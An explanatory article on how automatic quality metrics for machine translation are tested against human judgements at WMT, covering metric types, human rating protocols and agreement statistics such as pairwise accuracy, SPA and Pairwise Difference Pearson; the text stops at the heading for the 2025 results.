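# How reliable are automatic metrics for generated text, and do their rankings hold across subsets of outputs?

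## What is an automatic metric, and how is it tested?

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-generated text without a human judge. The text may be a translation, a summary or a transcript of speech. Many metrics compare it with a reference, a version that a person wrote or corrected. The best known is BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation. ROUGE is used for summaries, and word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, is used for speech recognition. Newer metrics are either neural networks trained on human ratings or general-purpose language models prompted to grade the text.

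Researchers test a metric by measuring how closely its scores agree with human annotators' scores for the same outputs. This is called meta-evaluation. Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event that began as a workshop in 2006. Teams enter translation systems, annotators rate the translations, and other teams enter metrics designed to reproduce those ratings.

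### Why people use metrics, and what a wrong ranking costs

Human evaluation is still more reliable than automatic metrics, but it is slow. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, a description of Google Translate's own metrics, note that new models now appear every month, too fast for a human study of each. In the quickest human protocol that WMT researchers tested in 2026, an annotator takes about 54 seconds per segment, the unit of text that gets a score, now often a paragraph. At that rate, one annotator would need about 90 hours to score 300 segments from each of 20 systems for one language pair. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, instead scored the official WMT26 test data by prompting OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which used 68 million tokens (word pieces) of input and 11 million of output.

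Because automatic metrics are inexpensive to run, developers use them to compare versions of a model and to filter training data. Translation companies can use them to decide which segments a human translator must check. Some systems generate several candidate translations and output the one with the highest metric score. Some developers also use a metric as the reward during training.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic metrics to rank the systems entered at WMT in 2025, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. The organisers warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to pick among their own candidate translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that human annotators placed Shy-hunyuan-MT considerably below the top systems,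 and that the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Metrics also helped decide which systems the annotators would read. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filter missed some gross failures. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic, or Modern Standard Arabic instead of the required Egyptian Arabic, and still reached human evaluation because the automatic scores did not reveal these errors. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to stop using metrics to drop weak systems.

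### What each kind of metric measures

Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), which a machine translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The example is useful for comparing metrics because the worst error is a single word.

**Overlap metrics** count shared pieces of text. BLEU takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the output and checks whether the reference contains it. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of runs that match, then

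BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, when it falls so that a system gains nothing by leaving out the hard parts. The counts usually cover a whole test set. On one short sentence, some shares are zero, and SacreBLEU, the software that WMT uses, replaces them with small values. Another overlap metric, chrF, compares runs of up to six characters. It combines precision (how much of the output appears in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference appears in the output) and gives recall more weight.

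Against the reference "We don't speak Italian", with punctuation left out, four possible translations get these scores out of 100:

| Output | Faithful? | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't speak Spanish | no | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 32 | 50 |
| We don't speak Spanish | no | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 59 | 61 |
| We do not speak Italian | yes | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 24 | 77 |
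| Italian is not a language we speak | yes | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 8 | 40 |

BLEU ranks both faithful translations below both wrong ones. The harmless change from "don't" to "do not" breaks up the runs of matching words, while "Spanish" lowers the score no more than any other unmatched word. chrF penalizes "do not" less, because it has nearly the same letters as "don't", but still ranks the freer translation last. Such errors partly cancel over thousands of sentences, so BLEU can be tolerable on a large test set and useless on a single sentence. ROUGE has the same weakness because it also counts overlap with a reference.

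**Embedding metrics** compare words by similarity of meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A pre-trained language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. BERTScore pairs words in the output and the reference by how similar their embeddings are, and computes precision and recall from those similarities. YiSi-1 works in much the same way but gives rarer words more weight. Such metrics penalize paraphrases less than exact matching does. But "Italian" and "Spanish" appear in very similar contexts, so their embeddings are probably close too, and swapping them may lower the score only slightly, even though that error matters most to a reader.

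**Trained metrics** use human ratings of translations to learn how to score new ones. BLEURT takes the output and a reference as input, and COMET-22 also takes the source sentence. Google's MetricX-25 adds a final layer to Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to produce a single score. Juraska and colleagues trained it first on many ratings, mostly by non-experts, and then on a mix of those ratings and scores from professional translators. Its input specifies the languages and the type of human score to predict, so one model can predict scores on two rating scales.

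How well a trained metric works depends on its training examples. Ordinary WMT data contain few translations that are fluent but unrelated to the source, or that leave out part of it, so the Google team added artificial ones with bad scores. The metric may not penalize kinds of failure that are missing from its examples. Lavie and colleagues point out that trained metrics do worse in domains absent from their training data. These metrics also tend to mark down translations into low-resource languages as a group, because most such translations in the past were poor.

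**Reference-free metrics**, also known as quality estimation, take only the source and the output. CometKiwi is a trained metric of this kind. To catch "Spanish" as a mistranslation of "italiano", it has to compare words across two languages, without a correct English version to check against. But it works where no reference exists, and a bad reference cannot distort its scores. Both advantages now matter in practice. In its instructions for the 2026 metrics task, WMT (2026) said that some language pairs would have no references, and that the references for the rest would be machine translations corrected by people or selected by a program.

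**LLM judges** are general-purpose language models prompted to give a score. In 2025 the WMT organisers gave twelve of them one fixed prompt with no worked examples. Most LLM judges there worked without a reference. Some prompts require the model to list errors before it grades. Garland and Berger tried six main prompting strategies and settled on one in which the model gives only the grade, with up to twenty segments from one translation system in each request. LLM judges can use context and instructions about tone, which overlap counts cannot. Their weaknesses are harder to predict from how they are built, because nobody can work out by hand why a prompted model marked a sentence down, as anyone can with BLEU.

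### The human scores that serve as the standard

WMT has changed its human protocol several times, and each change alters what a metric has to predict.

In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives an output a single score from 0 to 100. WMT collected these scores from 2015 to 2023 for nearly fifty language pairs, mostly from non-experts. The scores remain the main training data for learned metrics.

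In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, name its category and label it minor or major. A minor error generally takes one point off the score, and a major error takes five. An annotator who marked "Spanish" as a major error, and "I" and the exclamation mark as minor ones, would give the example −7. Since penalties add up, a long paragraph can lose far more points than a short sentence of the same quality.

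Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, lies between the two. Annotators mark minor and major errors without naming categories, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves on a slider. The 2025 guidance described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. Marking errors first makes annotators look closely before they score, but two people who mark identical errors can still give different scores.

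For 2026, WMT moved to contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol and the trials behind it. Scores go up in steps of five, and each band has a written description. A score of 85 to 100 means the translation transfers the meaning completely and uses natural language, while 0 to 20 means it needs complete retranslation. An output in the wrong language gets 0.

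In the main trial, professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations by nine machine systems and one human, with one, two, three or four outputs on the screen. Three worked best, cutting the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54 and increasing agreement between annotators. A good translation lowered the scores of those shown beside it by about half a point on average, which is small compared with most of the differences between systems. WMT adopted the three-output version for its 2026 evaluation.

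### How far annotators agree

Two people who rate the same translation often give different scores. In a small trial of ordinary ESA by Zouhar and colleagues, two annotators differed by 15.9 points out of 100 on average. When an annotator rated the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 5.9 points. Clearer instructions and the stepped scale reduced the gap between annotators to 13.4 points. In the main trial, which had different annotators and more systems, the gap ranged from 17.0 to 20.0 points, depending on the number of outputs shown.

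These gaps limit what we can learn from any test of a metric. A metric that reproduced one annotator's scores exactly would still differ from a second annotator's by 15 or 20 points on a typical segment, and we could not use the data to distinguish the metric's errors from the annotators'.

Average scores are steadier than scores for single segments. If the disagreements were independent across segments, a gap of 17 points per segment would shrink to under 2 over the 97 segments of the Japanese trial. But the best systems are about that close to each other. With three outputs on the screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2, a system named Algharb 82.6 and the human translation, in third place, 81.3. With two outputs, Algharb was ahead of Gemini. When annotators read one output at a time, the human translation came fifth, behind two more machine systems. There would therefore be little reason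 to fault a metric for putting these leaders in a different order.

Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that small open language models can agree with human judgements of whole systems more closely than human annotators agree with one another. This is plausible because a program judges every segment in the same way, while each annotator adds random variation. Agreement between annotators is therefore not an upper limit on a metric's score, but once a metric exceeds it, further gains may reflect the preferences of one group of annotators as much as the quality of the translations.

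Agreement between annotators also depends heavily on the kind of output. For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues took all translations that one annotator had scored below 10 out of 100 and checked how well a second annotator's scores identified the same ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that were correct. The F1 score was 98% for Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had written the wrong variety of the language, but 13% for Russian. A control metric that uses only the source text also reached 13% for Russian. Whether a Russian translation counted as catastrophic was therefore close to one annotator's opinion, and even a very good metric could not have shown any skill at finding such translations.

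### Whole systems and single segments

A test can require a metric to rank whole translation systems by average quality (the system level) or individual translations of the same source text (the segment level). Someone choosing a model to deploy needs the system-level ranking, but deciding which paragraphs to send to a human translator, or which of five candidates to output, depends on scores for single segments.

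A metric that agrees well with annotators at the system level may not do so at the segment level. In the WMT25 results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a judge had the highest system-level agreement. It scored 0.849 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while YiSi-1 scored 0.791. At the segment level, YiSi-1 came first with 0.558, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, behind even BLEU. Lavie and colleagues called the older metrics' strength on segments surprising and could not fully explain it. The texts were fewer, longer and harder than in earlier years.

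A metric can perform differently on segments and on systems because averaging cancels random errors but not constant ones. A metric with large random errors will misjudge many segments and still rank systems well. One that consistently scores a particular system's phrasing slightly too high may do well on most segments but rank that system above better ones.

Either figure is an average over a collection of outputs that somebody chose. For WMT25, the organisers selected source texts that a program had predicted to be difficult. They took about twenty systems per language pair and had people rate only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most. These choices are sensible, but they mean that the winning metric did best on that particular mixture. A user's own outputs may be very different if, for example, they all come from one system or are nearly all good.

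In an invented example, people have decided which translation is better in each of 1,000 pairs. The difference is plain in 900 pairs and slight in 100. Metric A gets 90% of the plain pairs and 55% of the slight ones right, for a total of 865. Metric B gets 88% and 65% right, for a total of 857. Metric A is more accurate overall, but a developer whose candidate systems are all good should use B, because the differences between their translations will mostly be slight.

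A metric can even come first overall and last within every subset. The full pool contains many pairs that match a good output with a bad one, or outputs from two different systems. These pairs count towards the overall result but drop out when the pool is split by quality or by system, so excelling at them helps a metric only in the overall ranking.

The problem may be more than arithmetic. In *North Small Translate*, which describes a translation model from Cohere, Kocmi, Berard and colleagues (2026) had people rate one strong system on the WMT24 test set and found that the set was nearly solved for widely spoken languages. They argue that with so few real errors left, differences in results from xCOMET, a trained metric of the COMET family, depend more on how the metric scores different word choices than on translation mistakes. A metric that ranks first on a mixed pool may therefore not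 rank first on only good outputs, only bad ones, one system's outputs or one language, so its rank should be measured separately in each case.

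## How is agreement with human judges calculated?

Researchers sum up a metric's agreement with people in a single number, and they have several ways to compute it. Two of these can rank the same metrics differently on the same data, even with only four translation systems:

| System | Human score | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| B | 85 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| C | 84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
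| D | 60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The human order is A, B, C, D. Metric 1 swaps B and C, and metric 2 swaps C and D.

### Correlations and counts of pairs

**Pearson's r** measures how close the points lie to a straight line on a plot of metric scores against human scores. If x stands for the metric's scores, y for the human ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

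A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relation. Metric 1 gets 0.99 and metric 2 gets 0.28.

Most of that gap comes from system D. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proves that Pearson's r stays the same if we replace the scores with the differences between every pair of scores, so we can see how much each pair counts. A, B and C lie within 6 human points of each other, while D is 24 to 30 points below them. The three pairs that include D therefore make up 97% of the sum of squared differences in human scores. Metric 1 puts D far below the others, so its r would be close to 1 for almost any ordering of A, B and C. Real evaluations contain such outliers too, and *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that they often lead to false confidence in a metric.

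**Kendall's τ** (tau) ignores distances and looks only at order. **Pairwise accuracy** (PA) does the same and is easier to read:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

PA = pairs in the same order / all pairs

Without ties, τ = 2 × PA − 1, so τ and PA always rank metrics in the same order. Metrics 1 and 2 each order five of the six pairs correctly, so each has a PA of 83% and a τ of 0.67.

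WMT has alternated between these two approaches. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces the history for whole systems. From 2007 to 2013 WMT used Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks. It penalizes a metric equally for swapping two neighbours in the ranking whether they are nearly equal or far apart in quality. WMT therefore switched in 2014 to Pearson's r, which takes distances into account but gives outliers great influence. In 2021 it switched to pairwise accuracy, partly to limit that influence.

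In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, a study of translation systems at Microsoft, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) argued for measuring pairwise accuracy, which is how often a metric prefers the same system in a pair as human judges do. They reasoned that people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. They also found that some metrics' scores fall in different ranges for different language pairs, which rules out a single correlation across languages. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET agreed with the human choice in 83.4% of cases and BLEU in 74.6%. For the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant difference in human scores, the figures rose to 96.5% and 88.2%. Pairwise accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the systems were.

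Leaving out system D shows the same thing on a small scale. The two metrics tied on the full set, but metric 2 is now clearly ahead, with all three remaining pairs in the right order against metric 1's two. Pearson's r is still higher for metric 1, at 0.92 against 0.70. Metric 1's one mistake is on B and C, which differ by a single human point. Metric 2 made a much worse mistake on the full set, where it put D above a system that people scored 24 points higher, yet pairwise accuracy counted the two mistakes as equal. Thompson and colleagues point out that the same fault had led WMT to give up Spearman's correlation.

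### Taking certainty into account

**Soft pairwise accuracy** (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed, gives partial credit according to how sure the people and the metric are about each pair. It measures certainty with a permutation test:

1. Take two systems' scores for the same segments.
2. For each segment, decide at random whether to swap the two scores, then compute the difference between the two averages.
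3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one.

A p-value near 0 means that the first system is better by more than chance would explain. A value near 1 means that the second is better, and 0.5 means that the scores do not separate them. The test runs once on the human scores and once on the metric's, and then

SPA = the average, over all pairs of systems, of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

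Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 turns SPA back into pairwise accuracy.

The p-values below are invented, because real ones would depend on the segment scores of systems A to D. For B against C, the human p-value is 0.40, close to a tie, and metric 1's is 0.65, so metric 1 gets a credit of 0.75 for that pair instead of 0. For C against D, the human p-value is 0.00 and metric 2's is 0.90, so metric 2 gets a credit of only 0.10. If both metrics get full credit for the other five pairs, SPA is 0.96 for metric 1 and 0.85 for metric 2.

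SPA also separates metrics more finely than pairwise accuracy does. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values, and most metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. For English to German in 2022, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct pairwise accuracies, with five metrics tied at one value, while no metrics tied under SPA. Of the 210 pairs of metrics, 163 differed by a statistically significant amount under SPA, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. The ranking of metrics also changed less under SPA when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the translation systems. WMT made SPA its official system-level statistic in 2024.

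One drawback of SPA is that it makes the annotators' uncertainty part of the target. If the human scores do not clearly separate two systems, a metric that does separate them loses credit, even if it puts them in the same order as the human averages. SPA cannot distinguish an overconfident metric from one that may have picked up a real difference that more human ratings would have confirmed. Noise in the human scores also affects plain pairwise accuracy. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, note that no metric should be expected to reach 100%, because the human order contains errors. They recommend publishing an estimate of the highest accuracy a metric could reach on the data.

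### Ties between single outputs

Two single translations often get the same score, whereas the average scores of two systems are almost never equal. In the 2022 WMT data for English to German, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source had the same MQM score, mostly because neither contained an error. The metric GEMBA-GPT-4, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 for a score, gave equal scores to 70% of the pairs, while the metric COMET-22 did so for only 1.3%.

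*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines the four versions of Kendall's τ that WMT used for single outputs between 2010 and 2022. None of them gave a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. In an example from the paper, people give six outputs the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which wrongly ranks one output above the other in all six tied pairs. The three versions of τ that WMT's organisers had devised themselves gave the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

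A metric could also raise its result by producing ties on the texts that were hardest to judge. If a metric gives every translation of a text the same score, τ is undefined for that text, and WMT left such texts out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues greatly raised the correlation of Metric-X, the 2022 forerunner of MetricX-25, by rounding its scores into a few equal steps.

The problem had distorted comparisons between metrics even without deliberate gaming. Under the version of τ that WMT used in 2022, MaTESe, a metric that marks spans of text as errors, scored 0.281 for English to German, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270. But MaTESe's score was calculated from only 773 texts, and Metric-X's from 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

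Deutsch and colleagues proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that counts correct ties as successes:

accuracy with ties = (pairs ordered correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

In the example with six outputs, the first metric gets 93% and the second 60%. This calculation penalizes metrics like COMET, whose scores have so many decimals that they almost never tie exactly. **Tie calibration** corrects for this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by less than some threshold. A program tries every score difference in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy. In the example, this raises the second metric from 60% to 67%.

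The threshold is chosen on the same data used to rank the metrics, and it may not suit other data. For Chinese to English, 23% of pairs were tied in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and a threshold chosen on one year's data worked poorly on the other's. Frequent ties also narrow the range of results. For English to German in 2022, a dummy metric that gave every translation the same score reached 53.4% because so many pairs were tied. The best metric, Metric-X, reached 60.5%, so all the metrics fell within about seven percentage points.

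### Which outputs to compare with which

Any of these statistics can give very different results for single outputs depending on how the outputs are grouped. There are three common ways:

- **Pooled:** put all outputs together, whatever their source text or system, and compute one figure.
- **By source:** compute a figure for the translations of each source text, then average over the texts.
- **By system:** compute a figure for the outputs of each system, then average over the systems.

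The names vary between papers. Deutsch and colleagues use "item" for a source text, but other researchers use "item level" for grouping by system.

In an invented example, two systems translate an easy text and a hard one. People give the two translations of the easy text 90 and 80, and those of the hard text 40 and 30. One metric, the difficulty guesser, gives 85 to both translations of the easy text and 35 to both translations of the hard one. Another, the quality comparer, gives 60 to the better translation of each text and 50 to the worse. Their Pearson correlations are:

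| Metric | Pooled | By source | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty guesser | 0.98 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Quality comparer | 0.20 | 1.00 | undefined |

With only two outputs in a group, a correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined, so correlations in real data are less extreme. But the difference is real, because the difficulty guesser cannot distinguish between translations of the same text and still does almost perfectly on the pooled data.

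The right grouping depends on how the metric will be used. Picking the best of several candidate translations requires a metric that agrees well with human judges when comparing translations of the same source. Choosing which paragraphs a human translator should check requires comparing outputs for different texts. A good guess about each text's difficulty is useful for this, since hard texts are more likely to contain mistakes.

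### Sentinel metrics

Real metrics can also pick up on difficulty. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) designed a way to find out which statistics this inflates. They trained **sentinel metrics**, which receive too little information to judge a translation properly. One receives only the source text, another only the reference, and a third only the translation, so a fair test should rank all three low.

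The WMT organisers included the sentinels in their 2024 comparison, and DiIanni and Deutsch compared their ranks under several statistics for English to German. With pooled Pearson correlation, the source-only sentinel ranked 13th out of 26 metrics and the reference-only one 15th. Both ranked ahead of BERTScore, YiSi-1 and BLEU, although neither uses the translations it scores. They did well because long or difficult texts tend to get worse translations from every system. Grouping by source removes this advantage, because a metric that uses only the source or the reference gives all translations of a text the same score.

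The translation-only sentinel is harder to detect because its scores do vary between translations of the same text. Those scores can reflect awkward or ungrammatical language, but not whether the meaning is right. The sentinel still ranked 11th with Pearson's r by source and 6th under accuracy with tie calibration, so grouping by source doesn't fully protect against metrics that use only partial information.

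### Which statistics separate metrics best

The sentinels are evidence against pooling, but a large comparison of statistics supports it. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve statistics on six datasets that cover summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. Each statistic combines Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's correlation with one of the three groupings above or with system averages. The paper used each statistic to compare 32 metrics, 18 of which were LLM judges that differed in the OpenAI model, the rating scale or the sampling.

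They looked at how well a statistic tells metrics apart by running a significance test on every pair of metrics and averaging the p-values, so lower is better. For consistency, they split the source texts into random halves 1,000 times and checked how similarly the two halves ranked the metrics, with 1 as a perfect match. Averaged over all the data, the results for Pearson's and Kendall's correlations were:

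| Grouping | Average p-value, Pearson | Average p-value, Kendall | Consistency, Pearson | Consistency, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| By source | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.739 |
| By system | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.618 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.486 |

Pooled Pearson correlation did best on both criteria. Kendall's τ on system averages, which ranks metrics exactly as pairwise accuracy does, did very badly. Each dataset had 5 to 16 systems, so there were few pairs to compare. The result supports the case for a finer statistic such as SPA.

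Gao and colleagues conclude that pooled Pearson is the best overall way to evaluate metrics, but their tests cannot show that it measures the right thing. A text's difficulty is much the same for every translation system, so a statistic that rewards metrics for guessing that difficulty could well produce consistent rankings. Grouping by source with Pearson's r was almost as consistent, at 0.768 compared with 0.774 for pooled Pearson. When the task is to choose between outputs for the same source, that small loss of consistency seems worth accepting, because a sentinel metric that sees only the source cannot exploit the grouped comparison.

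### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Grouping by source also has a weakness, because each correlation is calculated from very few outputs. If all translations of a text are perfect except for one trivial error, Pearson's r for that text depends entirely on that error. The text still counts as much in the average as one that some systems translated badly.

DiIanni and Deutsch designed **Pairwise Difference Pearson** (PDP) to avoid this while still comparing only translations of the same text. For every source text, they take the difference in human score between each pair of translations and the difference in the metric's score for the same pair. They then pool these differences from all texts and compute one correlation. If Δx is a difference in the metric's scores and Δy the matching difference in human scores, then

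PDP = Σ(Δx × Δy) / √(Σ(Δx)² × Σ(Δy)²)

When every system has translated every text, the result is the same as subtracting each text's average score and then computing the pooled Pearson correlation. A text's difficulty therefore does not affect it, and large differences in quality count for more than small ones. In the example with two texts, the difficulty guesser gets 0 and the quality comparer gets 1.

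These are the results for some of the 26 metrics on the English-to-German data from 2024, with ranks in brackets:

| Metric | Pearson, pooled | Pearson, by source | Accuracy with ties, by source | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.202 (17) | 0.282 (13) | 0.436 (17) | 0.208 (20) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
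| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

PDP ranks the translation-only sentinel lower than the other statistics do, though still above YiSi-1 and BLEU. To find out why, DiIanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each MQM error category that counted the errors people had marked in that category. Under PDP, these metrics tended to score higher the more serious their errors were, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Under accuracy with ties, this correlation was 0.30, and the number of errors mattered more. A metric that finds many small style flaws can do well under accuracy with ties because even a one-point difference decides which of two translations should come first.

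A second test treated human ratings as if they were a metric. WMT had collected two further rounds of annotation for English to German in 2023, and one would expect people to agree with each other better than any program agrees with them. PDP ranked these rounds first and second among the metrics, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth. This is evidence for PDP, but it is not decisive, because a program can agree with average human scores better than a single annotator does.

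PDP is also sensitive to extreme scores, as Pearson's r is. When DiIanni and Deutsch added random noise to the scores, PDP was less affected than either of the statistics that average over source texts, but a single extreme score could distort it more. They consider extreme scores a lesser problem than noise because researchers can spot and cap them.

### Adequacy and fluency

DiIanni and Deutsch consider it an advantage of PDP that the translation-only sentinel does badly under it, because they believe errors of meaning should matter more than errors of style. The choice of translation systems for a test can also change how much each kind of error counts, even if nobody intended it to.

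Adequacy is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, and fluency is how grammatical and natural it is. MQM adds the penalties for both into one score. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* that whichever varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. For example, if all systems are about equally fluent, ignoring fluency barely lowers a metric's agreement with the MQM ranking.

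They found that this favoured adequacy in all five WMT test sets they examined, from 2023 and 2024. The variance of the systems' adequacy scores averaged 0.36, compared with 0.12 for fluency. The official human ranking ordered 96% of system pairs the same way as adequacy alone, and 76% the same way as fluency alone. In 26% to 33% of pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so a metric's ranking could match only one of the two qualities.

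Part of this imbalance may be deliberate, since MQM and its annotators may give errors of meaning more weight. Another part comes from which systems happen to be in the test. Shayegh and colleagues tried to remove this second part by building artificial systems from the existing translations. The first system contained the most adequate translation of each text, the second contained the next most adequate, and so on. They did the same for fluency. On this balanced set, CometKiwi 22 XXL, which leans towards adequacy, fell from first to seventh of 13 in pairwise accuracy, while a version of MetricX they had trained themselves rose from seventh to third.

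*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead researcher, casts doubt on the artificial systems. No real system always produces the best or the worst available translation. Each artificial system's output is also unnaturally even in quality, which distorts the p-values that SPA relies on. The reversal between CometKiwi and MetricX also appears in plain pairwise accuracy, which does not use p-values, but that result still depends on the artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi also gave up on removing bias, because nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like.

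Instead, they keep the real systems and give some more weight than others. They describe the balance by

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

where both variances are between systems and take the weights into account. A β near 1 means that adequacy dominates. The user chooses a value, and an algorithm finds the weights that reach it while staying as close to equal as possible. Each pair of systems then counts towards SPA in proportion to the product of its two weights.

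To check that β works as intended, Shayegh and Kazemi made real metrics more sensitive to adequacy and less sensitive to fluency by known amounts. In all 11 datasets, the weighted test increasingly favoured the versions that leaned towards adequacy as β rose. The effect of a given β can vary in strength between datasets, so a user has to try several values.

They then compared variants of MetricX and xCOMET at different values of β, on two datasets chosen for contrast. The order of the metrics hardly changed for English to German in 2024. It changed repeatedly for Chinese to English in 2023, even though the weights stayed so close to equal that they affected the sample size no more than losing one of the 15 systems would. Controlling the balance between adequacy and fluency does not make rankings stable, however. The ranking of metrics also shifted when Shayegh and Kazemi removed systems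 at random, and that balance was not the main reason.

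## Which metrics have come out best in the yearly WMT comparisons?

In the early 2020s, trained metrics such as COMET did best in WMT's comparisons. In 2025 and 2026, LLM judges were best at ranking whole systems, and the overlap metric chrF beat COMET-22 at this in both years. Neither metric had changed, so this reversal must come from the tests.

### How a campaign runs

The organisers give the metrics teams the translations from WMT's translation task, with the source texts and any references, and each team returns a score for every translation. For the 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) released the test set on 23 July and accepted scores until 2 August. The organisers expected the human scores only around September, so no team could adjust its metric to match them. A public leaderboard let teams check that their files worked, but WMT (2026) computed its results from simple metrics instead of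 human scores.

In 2025, as Lavie and colleagues describe, each team could enter one primary metric and two secondary ones. The organisers added seven established metrics, two sentinels and twelve LLM judges, for a total of 48 metrics. The established metrics, such as BLEU, chrF and COMET-22, are the most useful for comparing years because they are included repeatedly without changes.

The organisers chose the half of the texts that people would rate in 2025 by using chrF to measure how much the translations of each text differed. Most language pairs got two sets of human scores, but the second set arrived too late for a full analysis, so the main results use only the first.

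WMT scores each metric in two ways per language pair, using SPA to compare whole systems and accuracy with tie calibration to compare translations of the same source text. It averages each score over the language pairs, then ranks the metrics by the mean of the two averages.

Many differences between metrics are not statistically significant, so WMT groups metrics into significance clusters. It compares every pair of metrics with a permutation test. Then it goes down the list from the best result, giving each metric rank 1 until it reaches one that differs significantly from a metric above it. That metric gets rank 2, and the process continues.

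The method can give two metrics different ranks even when the test finds no significant difference between them. Suppose three metrics get 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and only the first and third differ significantly. The first two then share rank 1, and the third gets rank 2. Neighbouring ranks are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The campaign also includes challenge sets, which are examples that researchers design to make metrics fail. The teams that submit metrics score the examples, and the designers analyse the scores. These results do not count towards the ranking. In 2025 they showed that some metrics gave good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, and that some had a consistent gender bias.

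### From 2008 to 2024

WMT's list of past data and its record of statistics together show how often the test has changed:

| Years | Main human judgements | Statistic for whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | Rankings of translations against one another | Spearman's correlation |
| 2014–2015 | Rankings of translations against one another | Pearson's r |
| 2016–2020 | Direct assessment | Pearson's r |
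| 2021–2023 | MQM and direct assessment | Pairwise accuracy |
| 2024 | MQM | SPA |
| 2025 | ESA, with MQM for two language pairs | SPA |
| 2026 | Contrastive ESA | SPA |

The early results don't reliably show which metric was best. Outliers can inflate Pearson's r, so a high correlation for BLEU between 2014 and 2020 is weak evidence that it could tell good systems apart.

Some of the clearest evidence against BLEU came from the 2021 study of Microsoft's translation systems, in which COMET agreed with people's choices more often than BLEU did. The WMT organisers' 2022 results paper, which had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title, found that trained metrics were more accurate and more robust.

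Trained metrics still performed best in the 2024 campaign, which concentrated on translations by large language models. They might have failed on these translations, because they were trained on ratings of older systems, which write less fluently and make different mistakes.

### The 2025 results

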